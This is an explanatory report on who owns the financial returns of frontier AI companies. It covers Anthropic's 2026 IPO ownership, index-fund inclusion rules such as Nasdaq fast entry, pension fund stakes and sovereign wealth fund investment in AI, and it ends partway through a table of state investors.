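# Who owns the returns to AI: pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, company pledges and public stakes

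## What it means to own AI's returns, and who owns them now

A handful of companies, known as frontier AI companies or labs, train the most capable general AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (part of Alphabet, Google's parent) and xAI (part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX). Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into them, hoping for very large profits. If those profits come, they go first to the companies' shareholders. Economists, politicians and some of the labs themselves have proposed ways to spread that ownership, or the money it brings, to more people. To judge these proposals, readers need to know what a share is and who holds the shares at the end of 2026.

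### What a share gives its owner

Kestrel, an invented company, has ten shares. Its founder holds six and an outside investor holds four. Each share is a claim on one tenth of whatever remains after Kestrel has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. If $100 remains and Kestrel pays it all out, the founder gets $60 and the investor $40. If Kestrel instead keeps the money and builds something useful with it, both still benefit, because their shares would sell for more. If a buyer pays $1,000 for the whole company, the founder gets $600 and the investor $400. These claims on profits and sale proceeds are called cash-flow rights.

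Shares usually carry votes as well. At one vote per share, the founder outvotes the investor six to four and so chooses Kestrel's directors, who hire and fire its chief executive. These powers are called control rights, and a company can separate them from the cash-flow rights. If Kestrel had issued the founder's six shares without votes, the founder would still collect $60 of every $100, but the investor, with 40% of the profits, would choose every director. Anthropic separates these rights in its own shares. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's filing for a stock market listing, one class of share has full cash-flow rights and no general vote, while a single founders' share has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.

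Percentages also change over time. Suppose Kestrel is worth $1,000 and needs cash, so it creates ten new shares and sells them at $100 each. The investor's four shares fall from 40% of the company to 20%, which is called dilution. The investor loses no money, because Kestrel has $1,000 more in the bank and is now worth $2,000, and 20% of that is still $400. But if the new shares sell for $50 each, they raise only $500, Kestrel is worth $1,500, and the investor's 20% is worth $300. The other $100 has gone to the new shareholders. Employee stock options also reduce the value of existing stakes in this way, because they let staff buy shares at an old, low price. So a promise to give the public a fixed percentage of an AI company means little until someone decides what happens when the company next issues shares.

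### Why ownership would matter more

Economists divide a country's income into pay for work and income from owning things, such as profits, interest and rents. The second part is called the capital share. Most households live mainly on pay, and capital ownership is much more concentrated than the ability to earn a wage.

In a hypothetical economy that earns $100, workers get $60 and owners of capital get $40. AI then takes over many paid tasks. Total income rises to $150, but the workers' share falls from 60% to 40%. Workers still get $60, while owners now get $90, more than twice what they had. A household that owns no capital gains nothing from this growth, so who benefits from AI in this economy depends on who owns the capital.

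Nobody knows whether AI will push incomes that far. AI that makes workers more productive without replacing them could raise wages, and competition between labs could pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. Still, some people in the industry share the worry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) describes his comparison with the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune at its height equalled about 2% of US GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, and Elon Musk's fortune is already about $900 billion. Amodei is not a neutral source, since he has a personal stake of about $20 billion, but his warning runs against his financial interest.

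Part of any profit may be economic rent, which is profit above what was needed to attract the capital and labor. If investors would have financed a model for a 10% return and a lack of rivals lets them earn 30%, the extra 20 percentage points are rent. In principle, a government or public fund could take some of that rent without driving the investment away, which is why so many of the proposals target it.

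### Anthropic's owners after its listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the clearest view of who owns a frontier lab, because it has just had to publish the details. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share. The IPO had raised $81 billion by the evening before, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy 147 million extra shares, which brought the total to about $93.5 billion by the time the offering closed (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic raised another $26.0 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies at the same price. The previous record for an IPO was SpaceX's $75 billion in June.

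Almost all of this money went to Anthropic, because existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares on offer. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million shares. Together, their sales account for nearly all of the 23.6 million. Buyers in the public offering ended up with roughly 8% of the company.

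Press reports give two different values for Anthropic at the IPO price, about $1.1 trillion and about $1.5 trillion. Singh explains the gap, using an earlier price range, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* The lower value counts only existing shares, about 13.2 billion before the banks' extra purchase. The higher, "fully diluted" value also counts shares that could be created later from staff options, unvested stock awards and convertible notes (loans that the lender can turn into shares). At $83 a share, a value of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. Every holder's percentage depends on which count is used. The seven founders together have about 12.5% of the existing shares but about 9% of the fully diluted total.

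Dollar values are shakier still. The stock closed at about $97 on its first day and at $88.91 on its second.

Amazon and Google are the two largest outside holders of Anthropic whose stakes are public. Amazon has 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares, according to the final prospectus figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. A slightly earlier filing had projected larger stakes, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Anthropic then raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, which diluted Amazon because it bought nothing in the private sale. Google's stake fell further because the share price also rose from $74 to $83, so its $10 billion bought about 120 million shares instead of 135 million. The banks' extra shares reduced each company's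 stake by about another 0.15 percentage points.

Amazon holds convertible notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6% if it converted them all into shares, though its agreement with the company limits when it may do so. Full conversion would reduce every other holder's percentage by about a tenth.

Anthropic's staff have claims on a further 2.8 billion shares through options and stock awards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values these claims at the IPO price, which gives an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Fore overstates this by describing it as wealth that employees now hold. Employees had not yet worked long enough to receive the stock awards, the total is before tax, and early employees have much more than the average (CNBC counts at least 400 with $100 million or more). But the options are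 very valuable, since staff pay an average of $2.91 for a share that the public bought at $83. If every option and award became a share, the other owners' percentages would fall by about a sixth.

No venture capital firm, the kind of investor that buys into young private companies, owns more than 5% of Anthropic, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and Lightspeed and Menlo Ventures own under 2% each. The investment firm Iconiq has a stake worth more than $26 billion, or a little over 2%. State investors also hold stakes. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, led a $30 billion round at a $380 billion valuation, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, and GIC (2026) names itself among the leaders of the next round, in May 2026. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's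 MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, single out GIC and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX as major beneficiaries, without giving a percentage for either investor. A public benefit fund that Anthropic set up before the listing holds 5% of the fully diluted shares.

The timing of these purchases matters as much as their size. Lightspeed led a round in March 2025 that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that investors in the spring 2026 round paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which put them 41% ahead at the IPO price. Ordinary savers could not buy Anthropic shares on an exchange until most of that rise had happened, though anyone who owned Amazon or Alphabet shares had an indirect stake.

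### Suppliers and cloud companies as shareholders

Amazon and Google had put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic by the time it listed, and at $83 a share their holdings were worth about $308 billion. Their accounts already include much of the paper gain of about $260 billion. Both companies also earn money from Anthropic apart from their shares, and both sell AI models that compete with Claude.

Anthropic pays cloud companies both rent for computing and commission on sales. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' online marketplaces, which keep a fee on each sale. Total revenue was $33.2 billion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), so cloud companies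 collected fees on about $14.6 billion of sales. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that partners who are also investors, customers, distributors and competitors have conflicts of interest that it cannot fully foresee.

The private sale in November added new shareholders. The seven buyers were Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Anthropic After the IPO*, five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The other two make memory and chips for the industry. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers Anthropic loans to help pay for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Not all of the $26 billion was new money. Google's $10 billion reduced the financing Anthropic could later draw from Google by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards an earlier promise to invest. The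 suppliers' contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares do not, such as rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing, though Zinner notes that this does not show that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year to September 2027, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Much of what the public paid for its shares will therefore pass quickly to suppliers, some of which are also shareholders. Like Kestrel's owners, Anthropic's shareholders get what is left after everyone else has been paid. Google and Amazon are also paid for computing, even if Anthropic never makes a profit, but investors who own only Anthropic shares have no such income. A public fund that bought shares only in the labs could miss much of the returns to AI if they go to chipmakers and cloud companies.

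### OpenAI, xAI and DeepMind

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in October, expected it to list in 2027. There is no public prospectus, so the best ownership figures are the company's own from its recapitalisation in October 2025. OpenAI then replaced an unusual structure that capped investors' profits with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public benefit. It said its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former staff and all other investors held the remaining 47%. The Japanese investment group SoftBank put its own share at about 11% in December 2025. OpenAI has since sold new shares to buyers including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, diluting the holders who did not take part. Microsoft and Amazon now each own part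 of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Investors cannot buy shares in xAI or DeepMind alone. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and paid xAI's shareholders in SpaceX stock, so their returns now also depend on rockets and satellites. SpaceX listed in June at a value of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, about 4% of that value. Musk remains the largest shareholder. Press reports from before the merger put his stake at about 42% of SpaceX's equity, but the merger and the listing will have changed that figure. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, so Alphabet's shareholders receive DeepMind's returns combined with those from search and advertising.

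The table lists these holdings. The percentages for Anthropic refer to existing shares unless marked otherwise, and they do not add up to 100 because many holders disclose nothing.

| Company | Holder | Part of the cash-flow rights | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting | Filing, via Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic | Google | 13.4%, non-voting | Filing, via Lichtenberg |
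| Anthropic | Seven founders | About 12.5% together | Calculated from share values in Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Anthropic | Buyers in the IPO | About 8% | Calculated from Anthropic's closing statement |
| Anthropic | Staff options and stock awards | About 15%, fully diluted | Calculated from filing figures in EconoTimes |
| Anthropic | Public benefit fund | 5%, fully diluted | Filing, via Lichtenberg |
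| Anthropic | Iconiq | A little over 2% | Calculated from a press report |
| Anthropic | Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures | Under 2% each | Press reports |
| Anthropic | GIC, MGX | No published percentage | Press reports |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% in October 2025, before later dilution | Company statement |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025, before later dilution | Company statement |
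| OpenAI | Staff and other investors | 47% in October 2025 | Company statement |
| OpenAI | SoftBank (part of the 47%) | About 11% in December 2025 | Company statement |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% before the merger with xAI | Press reports |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Buyers in the IPO | About 4% | Calculated from press reports |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | All | Alphabet owns it outright |

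### Five answers

People who think about who should own these returns have given five main answers.

- Savers already own much of AI through their pension and index funds, and will own more as the labs list.
- Governments should buy shares through sovereign wealth funds and hold them for their citizens.
- The companies should pledge part of their gains in advance, as a share of profits or as gifts of stock.
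- The public should have a stake of its own in the companies, of anything from 5% to 50%.
- Governments should leave the shares where they are and tax the returns.

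## The case that savers already own AI through pension and index funds

Over the past year, politicians and AI executives have suggested new funds that would give the American public a stake in AI. In October 2026, Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* pointed out that some of the biggest US public pension plans stood to gain from AI long before any of those proposals produced results. On this view, a retired teacher may already own a small part of a frontier lab, and anyone who wants a new institution has to explain what pension funds fail to do.

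### Why savings might be enough

A pension plan invests money from workers and employers and pays the workers an income in old age. Many Americans save instead through a 401(k), an account at work in which they choose from a menu of funds, commonly including index funds. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, in the list's proportions, regardless of whether they look cheap or expensive. When an AI lab joins a widely followed list, savers in the funds that follow it become part-owners of the lab without doing anything. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that experts expected this to happen with Anthropic.

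Pension funds can buy AI shares for their members without a new law, a deal with a lab or a decision about which citizens qualify. Their trustees already have a legal duty to invest for members, and they buy at the market price from willing sellers. Pension funds can also spread ownership beyond the US. A fund set up by the US government would presumably pay Americans, whereas Danish nurses and Latvian savers already own Anthropic shares through their pensions.

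Index savers also don't need to guess which part of the industry will make the money, because a broad index fund owns shares in chipmakers and cloud companies too. It owns part of the labs indirectly. Amazon and Alphabet together hold 28% of Anthropic, so a fund with 1% of each company has an indirect claim on 0.28% of Anthropic, worth about $4.4 billion at the price in early December 2026. Both companies have long been in the S&P 500, so savers in funds that track this index of large US companies had a small share of Anthropic's growth while it was still private.

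All this helps only people who have such savings, and many have none. Pension money reaches the labs through venture funds, direct purchases and listed shares.

### Venture funds

Venture capital firms invest money pooled from large investors, including pension plans. The firm typically charges a yearly fee and keeps about a fifth of the profit, and the rest goes to the investors. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reported that at least four venture firms were in line to make at least ten times what they had put into Anthropic.

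How much a pension plan gains from a tenfold rise in an AI lab's shares depends on how much the plan puts into a venture fund and how much the fund puts into the lab. Suppose a plan with $50 billion in assets puts $50 million into a $1 billion venture fund, giving it a 5% share. The fund buys $20 million of shares in a lab, and they rise to $200 million, a profit of $180 million. The venture firm keeps $36 million of that, and the plan's 5% of the remaining $144 million is $7.2 million. That is a high return on the $1 million of the plan's money that went into the lab, but it adds only about 0.014% to the plan's assets.

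The members may not see the gain directly either. WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026) describes the hope that they will benefit in one state. But most US state plans promise a pension set by salary and years of service, and a good investment does not change that formula. It leaves the plan with more money to meet its promises, which can reduce what the state has to pay in later. So part of an Anthropic windfall in a state plan may go to taxpayers, though legislators could also use it to raise pensions.

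### Direct purchases

Some large pension plans buy shares in AI labs directly rather than through venture firms. Canada's Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan invested in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round. PKA, a Danish pension fund for 370,000 nurses, midwives, social workers and others in health and social care, also bought shares in the company. PKA's investment director, Mads Skaaning, told the Danish press that the fund first invested a few million kroner two or three years before Anthropic's listing and then kept adding. It invested between 100 million and a billion kroner in total. By the end of Anthropic's first trading day, the stake was worth over 2 billion kroner more than PKA had paid, according to B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026).

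PKA's holding had therefore at least tripled. This is about the best result a pension fund could hope for, and it shows that ordinary workers' savings can be invested in a company before it lists. The gain came to about 5,400 kroner a member, or 0.4% of the 500 billion kroner PKA manages. The shares have since risen by another quarter, which would take the gain to perhaps 0.6%.

Other plans bought Anthropic shares in the IPO. The Latvian investment arm of Swedbank, a Swedish bank, is adding the shares it bought to all its "life-cycle" pension plans, which adjust their risk to the saver's age. Krautmanis (2026) reported in *Pensiju nauda ieguldīta MI gigantā; vai pensiju krājējiem jāuztraucas?* that Swedbank has 526,000 members in Latvia's second pension pillar, the part of the state system that invests contributions in funds. These savers did not choose the purchase, but a manager decided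 that the price was acceptable, a decision that index funds do not make.

### How a newly listed company enters an index

Each index has its own rules about when a new company may join. The Nasdaq-100 lists 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, and more than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow it. Until 2026 a newly listed company had to wait at least three months to join. Since 1 May a very large one can use a faster route, which Nasdaq calls fast entry. Nasdaq (2026) sets out the steps in its guide to the new rules:

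1. At the end of the company's seventh trading day, Nasdaq ranks it by total value against the companies already in the index. It must place in the top 40.
2. Nasdaq announces the result on the tenth trading day.
3. The company joins after the close of the fifteenth trading day, unless that falls too near one of the index's scheduled reviews.

The first was SpaceX, which began trading on 12 June. On 26 June, its tenth trading day, Nasdaq (2026) announced that SpaceX would join the index on 7 July. Anthropic's tenth trading day was 3 December, and Nasdaq announced its entry that evening. Anthropic would normally have joined on 11 December, but because the index has its annual reshuffle later that month, it will join with the other new members on 21 December.

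| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Ranking (day 7) | 23 June | 30 November |
| Announcement (day 10) | 26 June | 3 December |
| Entry to the Nasdaq-100 | 7 July | 21 December |
| Earliest entry to the S&P 500 | June 2027 | Late November 2027 |

Other index companies also moved quickly to add Anthropic. According to Parekh, MSCI, whose indexes many global funds follow, brought Anthropic's entry forward to 30 November, and FTSE Russell is adding it in December.

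The S&P 500 is the big exception. Its owner, S&P Dow Jones Indices, asked investors in April whether to cut its 12-month wait to six months for the largest companies. In June it decided to keep the full year, saying that exceptions "should not be granted solely based on market capitalization". Terzo (2026), in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)*, notes that a company must also show a profit both in its latest quarter and over its last four quarters combined, and that Anthropic recently reported a net loss. Terzo gives the example of a 61-year-old with $1 million in an S&P 500 fund. The fund will hold no Anthropic shares directly until late 2027 at the earliest, and might still hold none when he retires.

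### What a $10,000 holding contains

Once a company joins the index, funds that track the index have to buy enough shares to match the company's weight. Nasdaq limits that weight for companies with a small free float, which is the shares the public can trade, excluding those that founders, insiders or strategic partners hold. Nasdaq counts a company at its full listed value or three times the value of its free float, whichever is less.

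Nasdaq gives the example of a company worth $1 trillion that has floated 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion. The index would count it as if it were worth $180 billion, which in March 2026 meant a weight of about 1%. Funds with $600 billion between them would have to buy about $6 billion of its shares, or a tenth of the float.

JPMorgan expects funds to buy $12.7 billion of Anthropic shares when the company joins the Nasdaq-100 in December, according to *Anthropic将于12月纳入纳指100，或吸引127亿美元资金* (2026), from the Chinese news site 金融界. If $12 billion of the $800 billion in these funds, or 1.5%, goes into Anthropic, someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund will own about $150 of Anthropic. The fund pays for the shares by selling some of its other holdings, so the saver pays nothing extra and owns slightly less of everything else.

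Other estimates are much lower. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) puts the buying at about $6 billion, including $4.5 billion from a single fund, the Invesco QQQ. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of $4.6 billion. Those estimates would put $75 and $58 of Anthropic, respectively, in the same $10,000. The amount depends on the share price and on how many shares Nasdaq treats as free to trade, and both were changing fast.

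The slice should grow. Many of Anthropic's employees and early investors are not yet allowed to sell their shares, but limits on as many as 303 million shares expire on 15 December, and more will expire over the next year. Nasdaq updates its float figures at each quarterly review, and the company's weight rises with its float until the index counts the company in full.

Before the IPO, the analytics firm Intropic estimated that index funds and similar investors could end up with about 28% of the shares on offer, or roughly $19 billion, counting every major index, according to *Hedge Funds Are Positioning for an Estimated $19 Billion Index-Inclusion Trade* (2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation then expected, that would be less than 1.5% of the company. It is fair to say that savers already own AI through Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia, which have been in the indexes for years, but their direct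 ownership of a newly listed lab is still mostly a forecast.

### Savers arrive late and cannot refuse the price

One criticism of this route is that savers buy in after private investors have taken most of the gain. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December. If the price stays there until index funds buy, those funds will pay 46% more than the IPO price of $83 and about twice the $58.90 that private investors paid in the spring.

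Index savers are even less likely to match the early venture firms' returns. At $121.04 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.58 trillion, a little less than Meta. It would have to be worth nearly $16 trillion for an index saver's stake bought at that price to grow tenfold.

Early investors took a risk that index savers avoid. They put money into private companies, many of which fail, while an index includes only companies that have already become very large. Some of the difference in return is fair payment for that risk. It is hard to say how much, because nobody can observe the lowest return Anthropic's early backers would have accepted.

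The other complaint is that index funds must buy whatever the price, and that other traders know this. Philip Zecher, who runs Michigan State University's investments, told Institutional Investor that Anthropic and OpenAI would "quickly become just a commodity like a utility company" (*Investors See the Trillion-Dollar IPO as an Outlier, Not the Norm*). Unlike an index fund, an investor who believes that can decline to buy.

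A hedge fund can therefore buy shares as soon as a company looks likely to join an index, then sell them to index funds at a higher price on the day it joins. Index funds do most of their buying just before the market closes, because the index adds the company at the closing price. When SpaceX joined the Russell indexes in June, traders exchanged about $19 billion of its shares in a day, almost half of it in the final minutes, according to Randewich in *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*. If early buying has pushed up the price, savers bear the cost, but it is hard for them to notice because the index's return falls too, so the fund still matches it.

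SpaceX is the best evidence for this complaint. Its shares had risen 50% by their third trading day. After it joined the Nasdaq-100 on 7 July, they fell about 15% in six sessions as traders who had bought early sold to the index funds. Parekh puts the funds' purchases at about $8.5 billion and compares the funds to force-fed geese. A 15% fall on that sum is a loss of nearly $1.3 billion, but spread over $800 billion of savings, it costs someone with $10,000 about $16. The small size of each saver's stake also limits the benefit. If Anthropic doubles in value after it joins, the $150 holding gains $150.

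Six sessions are also too few to show whether SpaceX was a bad purchase for someone who will hold it for 30 years. Anthropic's shares may behave differently because more of them are free to trade. Staff could sell some from the start, and the $26 billion of shares it sold privately came with no limits on resale. The shares released on 15 December will add to the supply six days before the index funds need them.

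### Public officials' objections and Nasdaq's reply

In June, before SpaceX joined, the state treasurers of Oregon and Illinois and the comptroller of Maryland raised these worries in a letter to Nasdaq. Their state retirement systems cover more than 1.5 million people. The published copy of the letter, the Oregon State Treasurer's *Request for Answers Concerning the Nasdaq-100 Fast-Entry Rule* (2026), still has a blank where a description of the signatories should be, so the version they sent may differ slightly.

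The officials objected mainly to the timing. After an IPO, the banks that sold the shares may buy in the market for a while to support the price. The officials argued that the 15-day wait falls entirely within that period, when betting against an overpriced share is also difficult, so index funds would buy before the market had properly tested the price. SpaceX had floated only about 5% of its shares, against a median of 88% for the ten largest companies in the index, and at its expected value it would trade at about 94 times its yearly revenue. They asked Nasdaq to consider a wait of 30, 60 or 90 days, and to publish any study it had made of the effect on savers or, if it had made none, to suspend the rule.

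They also asked whether Nasdaq has a conflict of interest, since it earns money when companies list on its exchange and also writes the rules that decide when index funds must buy their shares. Parekh writes that SpaceX reportedly made early entry to the index a condition of choosing Nasdaq over the New York Stock Exchange. If so, part of what Nasdaq could offer SpaceX was guaranteed buying by index funds with savers' money.

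Nasdaq defends the rule by arguing that an index of the 100 largest companies misleads its users if it omits one of the largest for months. It says waiting periods were meant to keep out small and little-known companies, but companies now stay private for longer and are mature when they list. It also expects heavy trading in a famous company to settle its price sooner. Nasdaq (2026) reported that asset managers and other professionals who responded to its February consultation mostly supported fast entry. Some wanted it to be even faster, because other indexes admit companies after five to ten days. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical words, that the change could steer savings into unproven or overvalued shares.

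Nasdaq made the plan more cautious after the consultation by cutting the weight limit from five times the float to three. It says critics misread the limit as a way to inflate a company's weight. Under the old rules, a company with 10% of its shares on the market entered at its full listed value, or ten times its float.

That answer is right for companies with a float between 10% and a third, but it is weaker for SpaceX. The old rules barred any company with a float below 10%, so they would have kept SpaceX out, and the new ones made index funds buy it. The officials overstated their side too when they wrote that Nasdaq had removed decades-old protections, because the 10% minimum dated only from June 2024.

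The two complaints also have opposite remedies. Earlier entry lets savers buy closer to the listing price, while later entry gives the market more time to correct a bad price. Index funds that waited six sessions to buy SpaceX would have paid about 15% less. Index funds that could have bought Anthropic at its IPO price would have paid 31% less than its price on 3 December. S&P and Nasdaq have in effect bet savers' money on opposite rules, though two companies are too few to show which rule is better.

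Neither bet affects the gains made before the listing. Savers' share of those gains depends on the venture funds their pension plans choose, on managers who buy early, as PKA did, and on the stakes that Amazon and Google already hold.

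## The case for governments investing through sovereign wealth funds

Pension and index funds pass on AI's returns only to people who have savings in them. A government can buy the same shares and hold them for everyone in the country, including people who have never paid into a pension. Governments usually do this through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds assets such as shares for a country's long-term benefit. Norway's fund, the largest, is worth about $2.3 trillion, and its stakes in a few big AI-related companies come to roughly $32,000 for each resident.

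### How Norway's fund works

Norway's government deposits the oil and gas income its budget doesn't use in the Government Pension Fund Global, and withdraws money when the budget needs more than that income. It made the first deposit, of just under 2 billion kroner, on 30 May 1996, according to *The Finance Speech* (2026) by Nicolai Tangen. Tangen runs Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the arm of the central bank that manages the fund. NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* shows that by June 2026 the state had paid in 6,285 billion kroner and taken out 687 billion. Investment returns had added 15,210 billion, more than twice what the state put in.

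Norway's fund invests only abroad. About 72% of it is in shares and 26% in bonds, with a little in property and renewable energy. The finance ministry requires it to follow a benchmark index closely, so it works like an index fund. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

A spending rule lets the government use up to 3% of the fund's value a year, which pays for about a quarter of the state budget (Skjeseth, 2026, *Norway $2.3 trillion fund posts best quarter since 2020*). The fund has earned about 4.5% a year since 1998 after inflation and costs. At that rate, a fund of $100 that pays out $3 ends the year with about $101.50 in today's money and can keep paying indefinitely. If it paid out $6, it would shrink, and later generations would get less.

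Money from Norway's sovereign wealth fund goes into the government budget and reaches people as public services and lower taxes, not as direct payments. Alaska's oil fund also pays residents directly. In *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, Ma (2026) would rather governments also reinvest the proceeds of AI in the country's future capabilities than rely on dividends alone.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund is mainly a savings fund, which turns temporary income into lasting wealth. Other governments run stabilisation funds, which build up money in good years and release it when revenue collapses, for example after a fall in the oil price. Strategic funds have aims besides profit, such as building an industry at home or securing access to a technology. Many funds mix these purposes, but a fund's purpose affects whether AI shares suit it. Shares that could halve in value are a poor fit for a stabilisation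 fund, which may need its money in any year, while a savings fund can wait for a recovery. A strategic fund may accept a poor return if the country gets something else it wants, which makes its success much harder to judge.

### Which AI assets a fund might buy

*Lead, Own, Share*, which Jacobine posted in 2025, is a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis on how governments could use these funds to prepare for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of an industrial revolution. It considers all three types of fund and recommends three kinds of asset:

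- computing infrastructure, such as data centers
- the supply chains behind it, such as chipmaking
- shares in the frontier labs themselves, from minority stakes up to majority control

The paper compares AI with oil. Both can produce large profits for whoever controls a scarce resource, and a state that owns part of it can spread the money widely. But Norway's state owned its oil before anyone pumped it, while Anthropic's shares belong to other people and their price already includes the profits that buyers expect. A government that pays that price captures extra economic rent only if profits turn out larger than buyers expected. Otherwise it earns a normal return for the risk, like any other shareholder. The comparison with oil therefore works better for taxes or donated shares than for purchased ones.

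The paper's broad list of assets has more support. NBIM's largest gains in the first half of 2026 came from the supply chain. The chipmakers Samsung, SK Hynix, TSMC and Micron together earned the fund 499 billion kroner, more than a quarter of its total return, according to NBIM's *First half 2026* (2026). Nvidia ranked ninth, with 46 billion.

However, owning stakes in AI labs, data centers and power companies spreads risk less than it seems to. *Concentration and Convergence* (2026), the annual review of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds (IFSWF), points out that much of the money invested in AI developers goes on to pay for data centers, chips and power. A fund that invests in labs as well as their suppliers may have made one large bet on demand for computing.

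### Shares as insurance

A better argument for buying shares at the market price is that they provide insurance. AI could reduce wages, and so the tax revenue that pays for schools and pensions, while raising the profits of companies in another country. Denmark or Kenya could own shares in a San Francisco lab whose profits it cannot easily tax.

Suppose a country without AI companies of its own collects $50 billion a year in taxes on wages, and AI replaces enough workers to cut that revenue by $5 billion a year. At a 3% payout, the government would need a fund of $167 billion to replace the lost revenue. If AI shares tripled in value as this happened, about $56 billion of shares bought beforehand would grow to that amount. If AI instead disappointed and the shares lost half their value, the fund would fall to $28 billion, but the government would have less need of the money because the workers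 would still have their jobs and pay tax.

Even in this favorable case, the insurance costs more than a year of the country's wage taxes. It may also be poor value if many others want it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that expect AI to replace human labor at some unknown date. They save in advance, and accept a lower ordinary return on capital than on bonds because owning capital will also protect them when AI arrives. If investors already accept lower returns for this protection, governments that want it have to do the same.

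The insurance also depends on AI shares rising when workers suffer. If competition between labs passes most of the gain to customers, AI could replace workers and still leave the fund with little to pay out. Broad holdings would help, because they include companies that use AI well.

A crash would be worse. Benzinga's *Norway's $2.2T Sovereign Fund Models 'AI Correction' Crashing Nvidia, Broadcom* describes an NBIM scenario in which the boom in AI spending fails to raise productivity. Shares fall by 53%, bonds gain 10% and Norway's fund loses 35% overall. DW quotes a smaller loss of around 18%, but NBIM's own slides show losses of 20% to 37% across its four scenarios.

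If Norway then applied its 3% limit strictly, the yearly transfer would also fall by 35%, leaving a shortfall of about 9% in the state budget. Tangen warned in August that tax revenue could fall at the same time and the cost of unemployment benefits rise, Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* reports. The shares would then add to the loss they were meant to cover. So a state fund insures a country against AI that succeeds and enriches its owners, but not against an AI bust.

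Foreign shares also carry political risk. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Norway decided to sell its Russian holdings, worth about 25 billion kroner. Russia banned foreigners from selling shares in Moscow, and more than a year later Norway had still not completed the sale, according to IFSWF. The US is unlikely to do the same, but 55% of the Norwegian fund is in American investments, and any country that relies on shares in American AI companies needs the US government to let it collect the returns.

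### What state funds own now

Sovereign wealth funds manage more than $15 trillion, according to the data firm Global SWF. UAO Research's *The price of co-investing with a sovereign* (2026) uses Global SWF's figures to report that only about $15 billion of that went directly into AI in 2025. Other trackers report $46 billion for the first eight months by counting venture capital, or $66 billion by counting the Gulf states' commitments to chips and data centers.

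Most of the entries below come from IFSWF. Few funds publish the size of individual stakes in private companies.

| Investor | AI-related holdings | Dates and sums |
|---|---|---|
| MGX, Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX (through xAI), data centers | Closed its first fund at about $49 billion in July 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined a $13 billion round in September 2025 |
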